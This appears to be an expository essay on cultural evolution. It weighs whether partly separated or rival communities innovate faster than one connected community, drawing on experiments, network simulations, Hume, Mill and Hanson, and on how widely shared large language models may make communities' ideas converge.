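# Competing communities of ideas, innovation, and the effect of shared AI models

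## How ideas evolve within and between communities

Cultural evolution is change in ideas, skills and norms over time, as people try different things, learn from one another and keep some of what they learn. Researchers in this field disagree about what kind of society innovates fastest. Some argue that innovation depends on rival communities that hold different ideas and test them against each other. Others argue that one large, connected community innovates faster and can keep enough variety inside itself. The dispute now matters in practice because communities whose members used to learn mostly from each other can all consult the same few large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

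In a hypothetical case, two schools of plant scientists study the same fungal disease of wheat. The breeders look for resistant wheat, while the soil ecologists want to change how farmers treat the soil, which they think is why the fungus thrives. The schools publish in different journals, train their own students and distrust each other's field trials. Each is an epistemic community, meaning a group whose members learn mainly from one another and share standards for what to believe. Then both schools start asking the same LLM what to read, which trial to run next and how to interpret odd results, and a few years later their grant proposals look much alike.

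Both schools gain, since the breeders stop repeating a mistake the ecologists wrote up twenty years ago and the ecologists learn some genetics. The loss is harder to see. If the shared approach is wrong, nobody is still working on the alternative, and nobody has much motive to look for the error.

### Variation, copying and accumulation

*Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) defines culture as information that people acquire from others and that can affect their behaviour. Culture evolves through variation, transmission and selection. Variation means that a population has different ideas or practices. Transmission means that people learn these from one another, through observation or teaching, usually with some errors. Selection means that some spread at the expense of others because more people adopt them. All three processes were affected in Europe between 1300 and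 1600, when gunpowder from China added a new variant, Gutenberg's press changed transmission, and the Renaissance enthusiasm for Classical ideals changed what people selected.

People rarely copy at random. They tend to learn from prestigious people and conform to the majority, according to the entry on cultural evolution in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. They also copy whoever seems most successful, and *Cumulative Culture* (Derex, 2026) explains how this can improve a technique over generations even if nobody who uses it knows why it works. Conformity makes the members of a group more alike, but it can also keep neighbouring groups different, since a student who joins a group of breeders learns to think like them. Without a boundary between the groups, conformity pushes everyone towards the same majority view.

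Cumulative culture is the build-up of improvements until the result exceeds what any one person could have invented. *What is cumulative cultural evolution?* (Mesoudi and Thornton, 2018) lists four requirements for it: an individual changes a behaviour, others learn the change, the change improves performance, and the cycle repeats. Meerkat pups learn from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, a food the experimenters introduced, but this does not qualify because no meerkat improves on the practice. Homing pigeons do meet the requirements. In one experiment, researchers repeatedly replaced the more experienced bird in a flying pair with a naive one, and after five such "generations" the pairs flew shorter routes than birds that had simply practised.

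The pigeons were refining one route towards one fixed optimum, whereas human culture also branches, as when some hunters developed the bow and others the spear-thrower. These branches can join again. Recombination, which creates a new idea by joining existing ones, is now the more common route to a patent. Mesoudi and Thornton cite a study by Youn and colleagues, which found that the share of patents combining two or more earlier ones has grown since 1870. Recombination needs at least two different ideas, which is the simplest reason to care about variety. Populations can also lose what they have accumulated. Derex notes that small or isolated populations may lose skills, as prehistoric Tasmania apparently did, and Joseph Henrich's model of that loss is a main support for the view that large, connected populations do best.

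### Dead ends

Theorists often picture a problem as a landscape in which each location is a possible method and the height there is how well that method works. If there is a single hill, anyone who keeps walking uphill reaches the top. A rugged landscape has many hills of different heights, so someone who only walks uphill may finish on a low one.

Two choices are enough to show it. Suppose that potters can use coarse or fine clay and a low or a high fire, and that out of ten pots the following number survive:

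| | Low fire | High fire |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse clay | 6 | 3 |
| Fine clay | 4 | 9 |

A village that uses coarse clay and a low fire gets six pots. Changing only the clay reduces this to four, and changing only the fire reduces it to three, so cautious potters who change one thing at a time conclude that they already have the best method. A second village happens to start with fine clay and a low fire. It gets only four pots, but a hotter fire would give it nine.

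If the villages meet early, the second village sees its neighbours getting six good pots in ten and copies them, and both stay at six. If they meet after the second village has tried a hotter fire, the first village copies the whole method and both get nine. If they never meet, the first village keeps losing four pots in ten. The villages did best when they used different methods for long enough to test both fairly, then agreed on the better one. This is called transient diversity. Partial connectivity, in which groups work mostly apart but sometimes exchange ideas, is one way it could arise.

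The potters also face a trade-off between exploring new options and exploiting known ones. A potter who tries an unfamiliar combination gives up pots she could have counted on. She bears the loss if the trial fails, but everybody can copy her if it succeeds, so each potter would rather someone else explored. The second village kept experimenting because its potters didn't know about their neighbours' six pots.

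Separation does not help if the problem has a single hill, because it only delays the spread of the best method. Derex and Mesoudi (2020) similarly argue in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution within Evolving Population Structures* that where innovation does not depend on recombination, barriers to the flow of information both slow cultural accumulation and limit how far it goes. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on two empirical questions, how rugged a given field is and how much its advances come from combining distant ideas.

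### Numbers, groups, contact and variety

People who argue about connection and diversity often confuse four quantities: how many people there are, how many communities they form, how much the communities learn from one another, and how varied their ideas are. In the wheat case, the LLM doesn't change the number of scientists or schools, but it increases contact between the schools and may reduce the variety of their ideas.

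More people need not mean more ideas. Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty (2022), in *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits*, compare a population of 1,000 with one of 500. Ten generations ago the larger one shrank to 10 people and then recovered. If learners copy at random and one in ten invents something new, population genetics predicts 223 distinct variants in the smaller population and only 41 in the larger. (Culture may recover from such a crash faster than genes do, as they acknowledge.) The number that matters is the effective population size, $N_e$: the size of an idealised population, with random copying, that would lose variants by chance at the same rate. For a population that stays at $N$ people,

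$$N_e = \frac{N-1}{\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance in how many learners each person influences. With 1,001 people and a variance of 1, the effective size is 1,000. If a few teachers have such large audiences that the variance reaches 100, it drops to 10. It is tempting to put an LLM into this formula as a teacher with a billion pupils. But each role model in the simulations carries one variant, while an LLM can give different people different answers, so the comparison holds only as far as its answers coincide.

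In the simulations of *Pathways to cultural adaptation* (2023), people in larger populations became more proficient when the environment was stable, but they did not master a wider range of skills. A growing population may also form fewer groups. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (2025) traces the first moves that go players have favoured over the centuries. After the Second World War, these moves were most varied when players formed many small communities, and variety declined as players gathered into fewer, larger ones. The eras with the most opening variants had an intermediate number of players. This evidence is correlational and comes from one board game, and the internet and very strong go programs arrived during the same decline.

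Contact between communities brings in unfamiliar ideas, but it also makes the communities more alike, leaving them fewer unfamiliar ideas to exchange. Derex and Mesoudi argue that a larger population consistently helps, because more people keep a skill alive, while closer connection can also lead people to settle on similar solutions, as it did in a laboratory experiment. They add that ideas can fail to spread because people never meet, or because they meet but don't share what they know. In one hunter-gatherer population, knowledge of medicinal plants stayed mostly among spouses and kin, while knowledge of other plants spread more widely. An LLM could overcome both barriers. For example, a breeder who would never ask an ecologist for advice may take ecologists' results from a chatbot without noticing where they came from.

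Variety can exist between communities or within them. Two bands of ten hunters could specialise, one using only bows and the other only spear-throwers, or each band could have five hunters using each weapon. Half of all the hunters use bows either way. If the bands specialise, each weapon has a whole community refining it and teaching it to the young. Hunters in mixed bands can compare the weapons daily, so they choose between them faster, but perhaps too soon. Those who favour rival communities doubt that variety within a single community can last when people often copy whoever is successful. Their opponents think it can, given enough people and enough specialisation.

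### What an LLM is, and why models may answer alike

An LLM is a statistical model of text. Its developers adjust it until it predicts well which word comes next in an enormous body of human writing, then adjust it further using ratings that people give to its answers. Companies that do this separately still draw on much the same websites, books and computer code, and they all aim for good performance on average. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute explains that a statistical model that does better in common situations does worse in rare ones, which include the concerns of small groups and anything really new. If breeders have written nine papers on wheat disease for every one by an ecologist, several independently built models might well favour breeding, whoever asks. The two schools would then converge mostly because ecologists moved towards the breeders' views. Shared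 data and aims are a reason to expect similar answers from different models, but only measurement can establish how similar they are.

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare LLMs with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use what others know. A market price compresses many details about production into one number that buyers can act on without knowing those details. An LLM similarly compresses a large body of writing. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is indirectly dealing with thousands of earlier applicants. They also judged in March 2025 that AI systems were still very far from matching people's ability to find things out for themselves. That judgement is now out of date, but their account of where the models get their material does not depend on it.

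Brinkmann and colleagues reach a related position from the study of cultural evolution. They expect intelligent machines to alter variation, transmission and selection all at once, but leave open whether variety will grow or shrink. An LLM can combine knowledge from communities separated by language or discipline in ways that no person would. But it performs poorly for languages and communities with little training text, so its help with editing could erode what is distinctive in their writing. Farrell and colleagues also leave the question open, recalling that the sociologist Max Weber feared the deadening uniformity of markets and bureaucracy, while John Stuart Mill hoped that trade would acquaint people with other ways of life.

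### Hume and Mill on rival communities

The argument for rival communities is at least as old as the Scottish philosopher David Hume's essay *Of the Rise and Progress of the Arts and Sciences* (1742). Hume wrote that nothing favours learning more than having several "neighbouring and independent states" that are linked by trade and political dealings. The connection matters as well as the independence, because these states trade and read each other's books. Hume thought rivalry spurred them on, but he put more weight on the way small territories limit power and authority, including the authority of a great reputation. He argued that jealous neighbours do not accept each other's opinions lightly. A fashionable doctrine will be rejected in some state where it does not suit local prejudice, and only something close to "nature and reason" will be accepted in all of them.

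Hume's best example is from physics. The French were strongly inclined to follow Descartes, and other nations found the weak points in his philosophy. Newton's theory also got its most severe scrutiny from foreigners. Hume thought that the Greek cities had worked the same way, and that the variety ended when the Catholic Church became in effect one large state and its schools admitted only Aristotle's followers. His example of slow progress under unity was China, which had one language, one law and one revered teacher, Confucius. He also thought that imported art could discourage local beginners if it was too perfect, as he believed Italian pictures had discouraged English painters.

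Hume's evidence for this is weak. He chose a few cases that fit, and he described China as a European writing from a distance. He also held that small states tend to become free and that science needs freedom to arise, so we cannot use his examples to separate the effect of having many communities from the effect of liberty. He did warn that no subject requires more caution from a writer than this one, since few people cultivate the sciences and chance plays a large part among them.

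In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill credited Europe's progress entirely to its "plurality of paths". He argued that individuals, classes and nations had gone in different directions, and that each would gladly have forced the others to follow its own. Because they rarely succeeded, each in time accepted what was good in the rest. Mill also wrote that people who meet someone unlike themselves may notice a fault in their own type, a merit in the other, or a chance to combine the two types into something better than either, which is essentially recombination.

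Mill went further than Hume and looked for variety within societies as well as between states. Under liberty, he wrote, there are "as many possible independent centres of improvement as there are individuals". A single free country could therefore have the variety that Hume found among rival states, provided its citizens did not all come under the same influences. Mill feared that the English were losing this variety. People of different ranks and trades had once lived in what amounted to different worlds, but now they read, heard and saw the same things. He blamed education, better communications, public opinion and commerce, though elsewhere he hoped commerce would acquaint people with other ways of life. Such a society could, in his view, still change its fashions every year and invent new machines, so long as everyone changed together. But he thought this uniformity would be hard to reverse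 once it had gone far, because people who stop seeing diversity soon lose the ability to imagine it.

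## The case for partly separated communities

Hume and Mill argued from history. More recent researchers have used laboratory games and computer simulations to compare groups of equal size working on the same problem. In some groups everyone sees everyone else's results, and in others each person sees only a few of them.

Keeping people partly apart can preserve approaches they would otherwise abandon, because people tend to copy whoever is most successful. If everyone sees everything, the whole group adopts the first good result and quickly improves it. Each improvement makes the alternatives look worse, since a new approach is usually crude at first. People in separate groups also copy the best result they can see, but they see different results. One group may spend years on screws while another works on levers. When the groups meet, somebody can combine a lever and a screw to make a bench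 vise, which a group that had worked only on screws would not have. The vise example comes from Derex and Boyd's *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (2016).

### An experiment with two paths

Derex and Boyd tested this argument on 144 students in Montpellier, divided into 24 groups of six. The students played a computer game about developing a remedy for a virus. They started with six ingredients and mixed three at a time, with repeats allowed, which makes 56 possible remedies. Each remedy earned a score. Each student had 72 trials and was paid according to their total score, so a failed experiment cost the student money.

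One of the 56 starting remedies unlocked a new ingredient, A1, and another unlocked B1. The best remedy containing A1 unlocked A2, and the best containing A2 unlocked A3. B1 led to B2 and B3 in the same way. The two paths were equally rewarding, but a player could make a fourth-level ingredient only by using A3 and B3 together.

In twelve of the groups, all six players saw one another's remedies and scores after every trial. In the other twelve, the players worked in three pairs and saw only their partner's results for the first 36 trials. After that, one player at a time visited another pair for three trials and then went home for three, until everyone had made one visit. The groups reached the ends of the paths as follows:

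| Groups that discovered | Fully connected | Partly connected |
|---|---|---|
| A3 | 50% | 91.7% |
| B3 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Both A3 and B3 | 0% | 58.3% |

Every group that found both ingredients went on to combine them.

The fully connected groups were ahead at first. When one player found a useful ingredient, the other five saw it immediately, and in almost 70% of cases players adopted such an ingredient within two trials. Six people were then looking for the next step, compared with two in a pair. But these groups' best remedy stopped improving after only 35 trials on average.

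By then, changing paths meant giving up points. The best remedy made from the starting ingredients was worth 48 points, while a remedy containing A1 received a bonus of about 43 points on top of the score for its ingredients. A player who had A1 and wanted B1 had to go back to the starting ingredients and search for the one remedy that unlocked B1, scoring less on every trial. Few people would do that while their five colleagues' scores were rising. The pairs copied success just as quickly, but some had already started on the other path before they saw anyone else's results.

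Separation didn't always produce variety. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all the pairs happened to choose the same path. In the other two, the pairs started on different paths, but the less successful pairs saw a more rewarding remedy during visits, and the whole group converged before anyone had finished both paths. Derex and Boyd concluded that separation helps only if groups invent things faster than inventions spread between them.

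The experimenters designed the game to require joining two paths, so the result doesn't show how many real problems have that structure. The growing share of patents that combine earlier ones suggests that recombination is common, although an inventor can combine two patents without belonging to a separate community. Each condition had only twelve groups, but a difference of seven groups to none is unlikely to be due to chance.

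Derex and Boyd think that contact between distinct groups may help explain the Upper Palaeolithic, when tools of stone, bone and antler quickly became more complex. Archaeologists find more beads and other ornaments from this period, which may have marked group membership, and raw materials that had travelled long distances. We'd expect both if separate groups had come into contact. But contact also increased the number of people who could learn from one another, so the finds also fit the theory that this larger number made the difference, and Derex and Boyd admit that the two effects are hard to separate. They offer a way to test their view. If two populations are the same size, the one with more markers of group identity should have the more complex technology.

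### How much separation is best

Lazer and Friedman had found a similar advantage in a simulation published in 2007. They used an NK landscape, a problem with $N$ yes-or-no choices in which the value of each choice depends on $K$ of the others. The potters in the earlier example had an NK problem with $N = 2$ and $K = 1$, because the better clay depended on the fire. If $K$ is zero, people can settle each choice separately and the landscape has a single peak. As $K$ grows, the landscape becomes more rugged. Lazer and Friedman's simulated people searched for small improvements and learned from their neighbours in a network. Dense networks did best on simple problems and sparse networks on complex ones, according to Smaldino, Moser and colleagues (2024) in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*.

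Nobody in that simulation could forget a solution, and forgetting was hardly possible in the remedy game either, since players could click on an ingredient to see how to make it. Most skills are harder to learn, and a small, isolated group may lose one because its few learners all learn it badly. For this reason, Derex and Boyd expected real populations to do best with an intermediate amount of contact.

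*Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018) models both effects together. Its 600 simulated people develop inventions along a branching tree. Someone who has invented A can go on to AA or AB, but can reach BA only by learning from a person on the other branch. In each round, everyone has a 1-in-200 chance of inventing something, then copies the inventions of their own group, making more mistakes with the more complex ones. They also have a 1-in-100 chance of visiting another group.

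The model includes a number, $r$, for how much invention depends on variety. To improve on an item of complexity $C$, a person must already know about

$$C^{\,r}$$

different items. Someone who has climbed a single branch to level three knows three items. That is enough if $r = 1$. If $r = 1.6$, it takes about six items, since $3^{1.6} \approx 5.8$, so this person has to learn some from other branches.

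When $r$ was 1, a single group of 600 reached the most complex inventions, and any division reduced that complexity. Five groups of 120 did best when $r$ was 1.3, and ten groups of 60 did best when it was 1.6. At these higher values, the single group could have remembered more complex inventions, but it had become too uniform to produce them. Sixty groups of ten kept losing what they invented. They didn't even have the greatest variety, because most of the tree's branches are near the top, which they never reached.

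More frequent visits could cancel the benefit of having separate groups. When Derex and colleagues raised the chance of a visit from 1% to 10% per round, the ten groups came to know much the same things and their inventions became simpler. Creanza and colleagues (2017) simulated three populations in *Greater than the sum of its parts?* and found that occasional migrants set off bursts of invention while each population kept many tools of its own. When migration was a hundred times as frequent, the three behaved much like one large population. In the wheat example, then, how often the breeders and ecologists exchange ideas matters as well as whether they do.

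The pattern of links could matter too, even if everyone has the same number of contacts. Cantor, Chimento and colleagues (2021), in *Social network architecture and the tempo of cumulative cultural evolution*, simulated a version of the remedy game with populations of 64, 144 and 324. They compared six patterns, ranging from random links to small clusters nested inside larger ones. Fully connected networks took about 65% longer than random networks of the same size to combine the two paths. (This estimate comes from a regression on the logarithm of time, so it isn't a simple ratio of rounds.)

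None of the six patterns was best in all conditions. When discoveries spread to all of a person's contacts at once, the nested clusters, which resemble how modern hunter-gatherers live, came last in seven of the eleven combinations of population size and number of links that Cantor and colleagues tried. Earlier work had led researchers to expect that this arrangement would speed up innovation. The differences between partly connected networks were usually small compared with the effect of luck. In small populations, for example, one path sometimes spread to everybody before anyone had started on the other. Combined products also spread less easily in the more structured networks. These results are a reason to avoid connecting everyone to everyone, but they offer little guidance about which network to build instead.

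In *Innovation-facilitating networks create inequality*, Moser and Smaldino (2023) used the same game and found that many small cliques with weak links between them did better than a few large cliques. In the less connected networks, somebody joined the two paths sooner, but the simulated people's results were more unequal at that moment. Some inequality seems unavoidable, because keeping several approaches alive means that some people are using the worse ones, as the second village of potters did at first.

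Variety can disappear even if nobody is trying to copy the best. Smolla and Akçay (2019), in *Cultural selection shapes network structure*, simulated people who are more likely to learn a skill the more often they see it. If everyone has one of 100 skills, distributed at random, the chance that at least two of your neighbours share a skill is 14% with six neighbours and 87% with twenty. People with many neighbours therefore see some skills repeatedly and learn those, which makes those skills more common still. The densely connected populations ended up with a few skills that everyone performed well, while the sparsely connected ones kept many more skills but never became very good at any of them.

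These simulations produce consistent results, but they aren't independent evidence. Two of them reuse the game from the 2016 experiment, and the rules of the simulation of 600 people build in the dependence on variety. The simulations show which assumptions make separation useful, but not whether wheat research or software engineering meets those assumptions.

### How bad luck spreads

Separation might also protect a community from misleading evidence, and this argument doesn't depend on combining ideas. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) describes four medical researchers, A to D, comparing a new treatment with an old one. They know how well the old treatment works. The new one is better, but they are unsure of this and put the probability at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 respectively. Each works on the treatment she thinks is better, so only C and D test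 the new one.

Both get disappointing results. Such a result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. By Bayes's rule, a researcher who sees a result should revise her odds as follows:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{better})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{worse})}$$

Each disappointing result therefore multiplies the odds by $0.4/0.6$, or two thirds. D starts with odds of $0.66/0.34 \approx 1.94$. Her own result reduces them to 1.29, a probability of 0.56. If she also hears about C's result, they fall to 0.86, a probability of 0.46, and she gives up on the new treatment. The same calculation for all four gives:

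| Researcher | Belief at the start | If everyone sees both results | If each sees only her own |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

If they share everything, all four end up below 0.5 and return to the old treatment. They learn nothing more about the new treatment by working on the old one, so they never find out they were wrong. If they keep their results to themselves, D runs another trial and has a chance to correct the error. The error came from bad luck rather than bad reasoning. There was a 16% chance of two disappointing results in a row, even though the new treatment was better.

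Zollman then simulated larger groups over many rounds, using a model by the economists Bala and Goyal. He compared a ring, in which each researcher sees the results of two neighbours, with a complete network, in which everyone sees all the results. In groups of up to about ten, researchers in the ring settled on the better treatment more often, but those in the complete network settled faster. He also tried every possible network of six people. In four of the five most reliable, removing any single link would have split the network in two.

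Bala and Goyal studied what happens when everyone watches the same few people. In an infinitely long line of researchers who see only their immediate neighbours, everyone eventually converges on the truth, given mild assumptions about their initial beliefs. If the line also has a "royal family" whose results everyone sees, a run of bad luck in the royal family can mislead the entire population. Zollman tested a small version, a ring with one researcher in the middle whom all the others could see. It was less reliable than the plain ring but more reliable than the complete network. He concluded that the total amount of connection reduced reliability, rather than the presence of a central researcher in itself.

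Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, repeated the simulations with a wider range of success rates and community sizes. Zollman had set the success rates at 0.5 for the old treatment and 0.501 for the new one, a difference of one patient in a thousand. With ten researchers each treating 1,000 patients per round, the ring's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the new treatment's rate was 0.51, and disappeared at 0.525. The advantage also shrank as the community grew. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, the complete network found the better treatment in 99.12% of runs, compared with 100% for the ring. The complete network took 20 rounds on average, and the ring took 1,977.

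The benefit therefore exists only where learning is hard, with few researchers, little data per round and two methods that are nearly equal. But when the methods are nearly equal, choosing the wrong one does little harm. At 0.501 the mistaken community loses one recovery per thousand patients, and a hundred times as many rounds is a long delay to avoid that loss. The stakes may be higher if each researcher has only a handful of patients, as could happen with a rare disease, because then even a large difference between treatments is hard to see.

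Rosenstock and colleagues point out that it would be odd to respond to a shortage of data by sharing less of it. They prefer other ways to prevent hasty agreement, such as requiring more evidence before anybody drops a theory. They accept Zollman's broader claim that a community needs a temporary diversity of beliefs, which held in every model they discussed. Zollman himself is now cautious about networks. His *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025) begins from the conclusion that a network's structure has no simple relationship to what its members come to believe, because so much depends on what they are trying to learn.

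### A contrary experiment

*Collaborative learning in networks* (Mason and Watts, 2012) posed the most direct challenge to the case for separation. Mason and Watts ran 256 web-based experiments in which groups of 16 people searched a map for the most rewarding position. Networks that spread information quickly did better, even though the map had several peaks in reward and so should have favoured networks that spread it slowly.

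Derex and Boyd replied that the map was the wrong kind of problem because players could jump from any position to any other. Even if a whole group was stuck on a low peak, one lucky jump could reveal a higher one. Technology usually doesn't allow this. Nobody could have jumped to the steam engine without pumps and metalworking. In Derex and Boyd's game, a player without A2 couldn't make A3 by guessing, and leaving a path meant starting again at the bottom of another, so a single jump brought no gain.

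This is a good reply, and it narrows the claim. Separation should help most when each discovery depends on earlier ones and changing direction means starting over. But this can't be the whole explanation, because slower networks have also done better in experiments that had no two paths to combine. Mason himself, with Jones and Goldstone, had found in 2008 that when a search problem had several peaks, a network made mostly of local links did better than a fully connected one. *Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020) reports a data science competition in which groups with slow-spreading networks found better solutions than groups with fast ones in every trial.

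Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how people behave within the networks. Mason and Watts attributed their result to how individuals chose between exploring new solutions and exploiting known ones. Smaldino and colleagues note that people in their fully connected groups kept trying different things, whereas people in most simulations copy whatever is working best. In *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) produced either result in a simulation by changing how people learned from others. In a more recent model, from *Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025), sparse networks did better when people mostly copied one another, and dense networks did better when they mostly worked on solutions together. Experiments are therefore more likely to favour separation when the people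 in them copy one another readily.

### Variety that lasts long enough

Smaldino and colleagues think that separation works because it delays agreement. They reviewed six families of models, including NK landscapes, Zollman's researchers, the remedy game and models of learning within companies. They concluded that anything that prolongs transient diversity improves the solution a group finally agrees on, but makes the group take longer to reach it. In a 1991 model of a company, for instance, the organisation learned more about the outside world if its employees were slow to adopt its beliefs. Sparse networks can cause this delay, but so can stubbornness and errors in copying. A single connected community might therefore get the same benefit without separation.

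The principle is plausible and helps reconcile results that otherwise look contradictory. If Mason and Watts's players stayed varied while seeing everything, they already had the diversity that separation is supposed to provide. But the principle is hard to test, because a group that does well after a long disagreement fits it, and one that does badly can be said to have had too much diversity. Smaldino and colleagues acknowledge that the experimental support is mixed. In a review of studies of real teams, for example, only variety in members' specialisms was consistently associated with better performance.

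The reviewed models also share some convenient assumptions: the problem is well defined, people agree about which of two solutions is better, and they have the same goals. The breeders and the ecologists don't agree about what counts as a good result. Breeders might judge a method by this year's harvest, and ecologists by the state of the soil in ten years. The two groups could preserve their differences for decades and never reach the stage where everyone adopts the better method.

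### Separate groups without rivalry

The people in these studies were separate, but they weren't rivals. In the remedy game, the experimenters paid each player for their own score, and no pair gained when another did badly. Visitors saw everything their hosts did and took it home. In the simulation of 600 people, visitors brought all their inventions along, and Zollman's researchers reported every result truthfully to their neighbours. The studies therefore support combining separate work with generous sharing. They don't test Hume's claim that jealousy between neighbours makes them better critics, or the idea that competition eliminates whole cultures that have stopped working.

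Real rivals might share less. A company that has reached A3 could keep it secret, or patent it and refuse to license it to the company that has B3, in which case nobody gets the fourth ingredient. Rivals may also refuse to believe each other. Smaldino and colleagues describe simulations by Fazelpour and Steel in which a little distrust between two groups helped them reach the right answer, because each group held on to its own view for longer. But when distrust is strong, people ignore useful evidence, and much of the population can get stuck with a false belief.

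Distrust can also be one-sided. Wu (2022) simulated a dominant group that ignored the results of a marginalised one, while the marginalised group learned from both. Compared with a population without this bias, the marginalised group was more likely to reach the truth and the dominant group was less likely. If the breeders never read the ecologists' papers but the ecologists read both groups' papers, the ecologists could end up with the better account of wheat disease and have trouble getting any breeder to look at it.

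## The case for competition between whole cultures

A breeder who wants to try a new way of crossing wheat can do it next season and show her colleagues the result. If she thinks her field is wrong to ignore ecologists, that is harder to act on, because editors and hiring committees judge her by the standards that breeders already share. If she relies on ecologists' data, a hiring committee may reject her even if the data are good.

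Some scholars of cultural evolution think that norms, status markers and institutions rarely improve from inside a community. Norms are shared standards of behaviour, status markers are whatever earns people respect, and institutions are the rules that structure how people deal with one another. One person can't easily test an alternative, because these things work only if most people go along with them. Improving them would then take many communities with different norms, and some way for the better norms to displace the worse. This process is harsher than the exchange of techniques that partial connectivity allows, because communities with bad norms have to shrink, dissolve or give up their ways.

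### How norms spread between groups

Cultural group selection is the spread of norms or practices because the groups that have them outlast or outgrow other groups, or because other groups copy them. It can work only if groups stay different even as people move between them. Conformity and punishment help keep them different.

Suppose that every family in a village must give a feast costing 20 coins, and that the neighbours boycott any family that refuses, costing it 50 coins. Every family gives the feast, because although they would all be 20 coins richer without the custom, a family that dropped it alone would end up 30 coins worse off. The boycott holds if the village also punishes anyone who trades with the refusers. Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, quotes Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two founders of the theory, as saying that punishment can stabilise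 any behaviour, useful or destructive, as long as being punished leaves people worse off than complying would.

Nothing inside the village ends the feast. But if the next village has no such custom, its way of life can spread by four routes. That village may spend the savings on weapons and conquer its neighbour. It may raise more children and found new villages. Families who are tired of feasts may move there. Or the first village may notice that its neighbour is richer and copy it. Researchers can partly tell these routes apart because, according to *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition*, only direct conflict should make people behave differently when they face a rival group. Smith cites an estimate that a trait takes more than 500 years to spread through conflict between groups, while migration and imitation can work faster.

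Groups do displace one another. Farmers replaced hunter-gatherers and Europeans colonised the Americas, and Smith treats such cases as beyond dispute. But the winners also had better technology and larger numbers, so it is hard to say how much their norms contributed. *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* (Handley and Mathew, 2020) reports more direct evidence from 759 people in nine clans of four herding peoples in Kenya. People were more willing to cooperate with members of another group if its culture resembled their own, as the theory predicts. However, the study surveyed existing norms, and Smith warns that data from a single point in time can rarely distinguish the theory from its rivals.

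### Hanson's argument for fragmentation

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, applied this kind of reasoning to innovation. His essay *To Innovate, Unify or Fragment?* begins with the opposing evidence, which suggests that the world should unify. Larger integrated systems seem to innovate faster. Languages with more users, including programming languages, gain words and tools more quickly. The software ecosystems around Apple and Google benefit from more suppliers and users, and larger cities, firms and economies produce more innovation per person. The usual explanation is that more people try more things and have more earlier inventions to combine.

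Hanson believes that over the past half billion years, more biological innovation occurred on land than in the sea, more on the coasts than in the interior of either, and more near rivers. Habitats in those places are fragmented, so each species has fewer members. If the same explanation held in biology, as it should, the most inventive species would instead be those with huge populations in vast continuous habitats such as the open ocean, and most other species would descend from them.

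He considers several reasons for this, including that large things tend to be old and old things decay. The most important for his argument is the collective trap, such as the peacock's tail. A peahen who chose a short-tailed mate would have short-tailed sons whom other peahens would reject, so the taste for long tails persists even though it burdens every male. The feast custom persists for a similar reason. The members of a species can't escape such a trap individually, but another species without the burden can replace them.

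Hanson argues that human cultures fall into traps too, and that this is why relatively isolated empires keep rising and then falling. Humanity as a whole has escaped so far because other cultures were there to take over. Once a single integrated culture has replaced them all, nothing will remove its traps. Hanson concludes that innovation requires fragmentation. He considers a unified world culture the most likely "great filter" still ahead, a barrier that stops civilisations from lasting long enough to spread into space.

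### Species, firms and empires

Hanson gives no figures for the biological pattern. In *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, an interviewer asked him how large the difference was, and he called it substantial but said he would have to go back to the papers. Even if the pattern is real, fragmentation may not explain it. By his own description, the habitats that produce more innovations also change more and allow more movement, and land differs from sea in many other ways. Counting descendants can also mislead, because a river system that keeps splitting populations will produce many species whether or not those species are better than others.

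Cultures also differ from species in that they can copy improvements, such as a better law, from their neighbours. The entry on cultural evolution in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that analogies with biology leave basic questions open, including what the "culture" that evolves is.

Companies may be a closer comparison. A division that finds a better method can share it with other divisions, but it has to follow the company's paperwork rules, so those rules improve mainly when companies with better rules outcompete others. In the interview, Hanson said, again without figures, that industries with many small firms innovate more overall. The essay had said that larger firms innovate more per person. Both could be true, but then the case for fragmentation depends on which effect is bigger.

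The interviewer objected that a finance department may have more in common with finance departments elsewhere than with its own company's engineers. Hanson accepted that different habits vary at different scales. He said he worries most about those that only very large groups can change, such as laws and moral rules.

To support his claim about empires, Hanson would have to show that isolated empires fell sooner than those with strong rivals nearby, or invented less before they fell. He doesn't make that comparison. A list of fallen empires can't show that isolation ruined them, because empires with strong rivals fell too. Rome, his favourite example, is a poor one because it spent centuries fighting the Parthians and Persians. Drought, disease or invasion can also end an empire whose norms are sound. Both the biological claim and the claim about empires are still hypotheses, and Hanson's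 case that traps are common depends on at least one of them.

### Cultural drift

Hanson's later argument relies more on recent history. In his use, cultural drift is change in shared norms that selection does too little to correct. He compares selection to steering a car. A driver stays on the road if it is fairly straight and the car is slow and responsive, but crashes if enough of these conditions get worse. He thinks four conditions have got worse for cultures:

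| | Around 1700 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cultures | Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, each of about a thousand people | Perhaps one to ten, with a single worldwide elite culture |
| Selection | War, famine and disease could destroy a culture with bad norms | Cultures rarely die, and differences in birth rates work slowly |
| Change in circumstances | The world economy doubled in about 1,000 years | It doubles in less than 20 |
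| Change from within | Slow, and mostly unnoticed | Activists and youth movements change norms on purpose |

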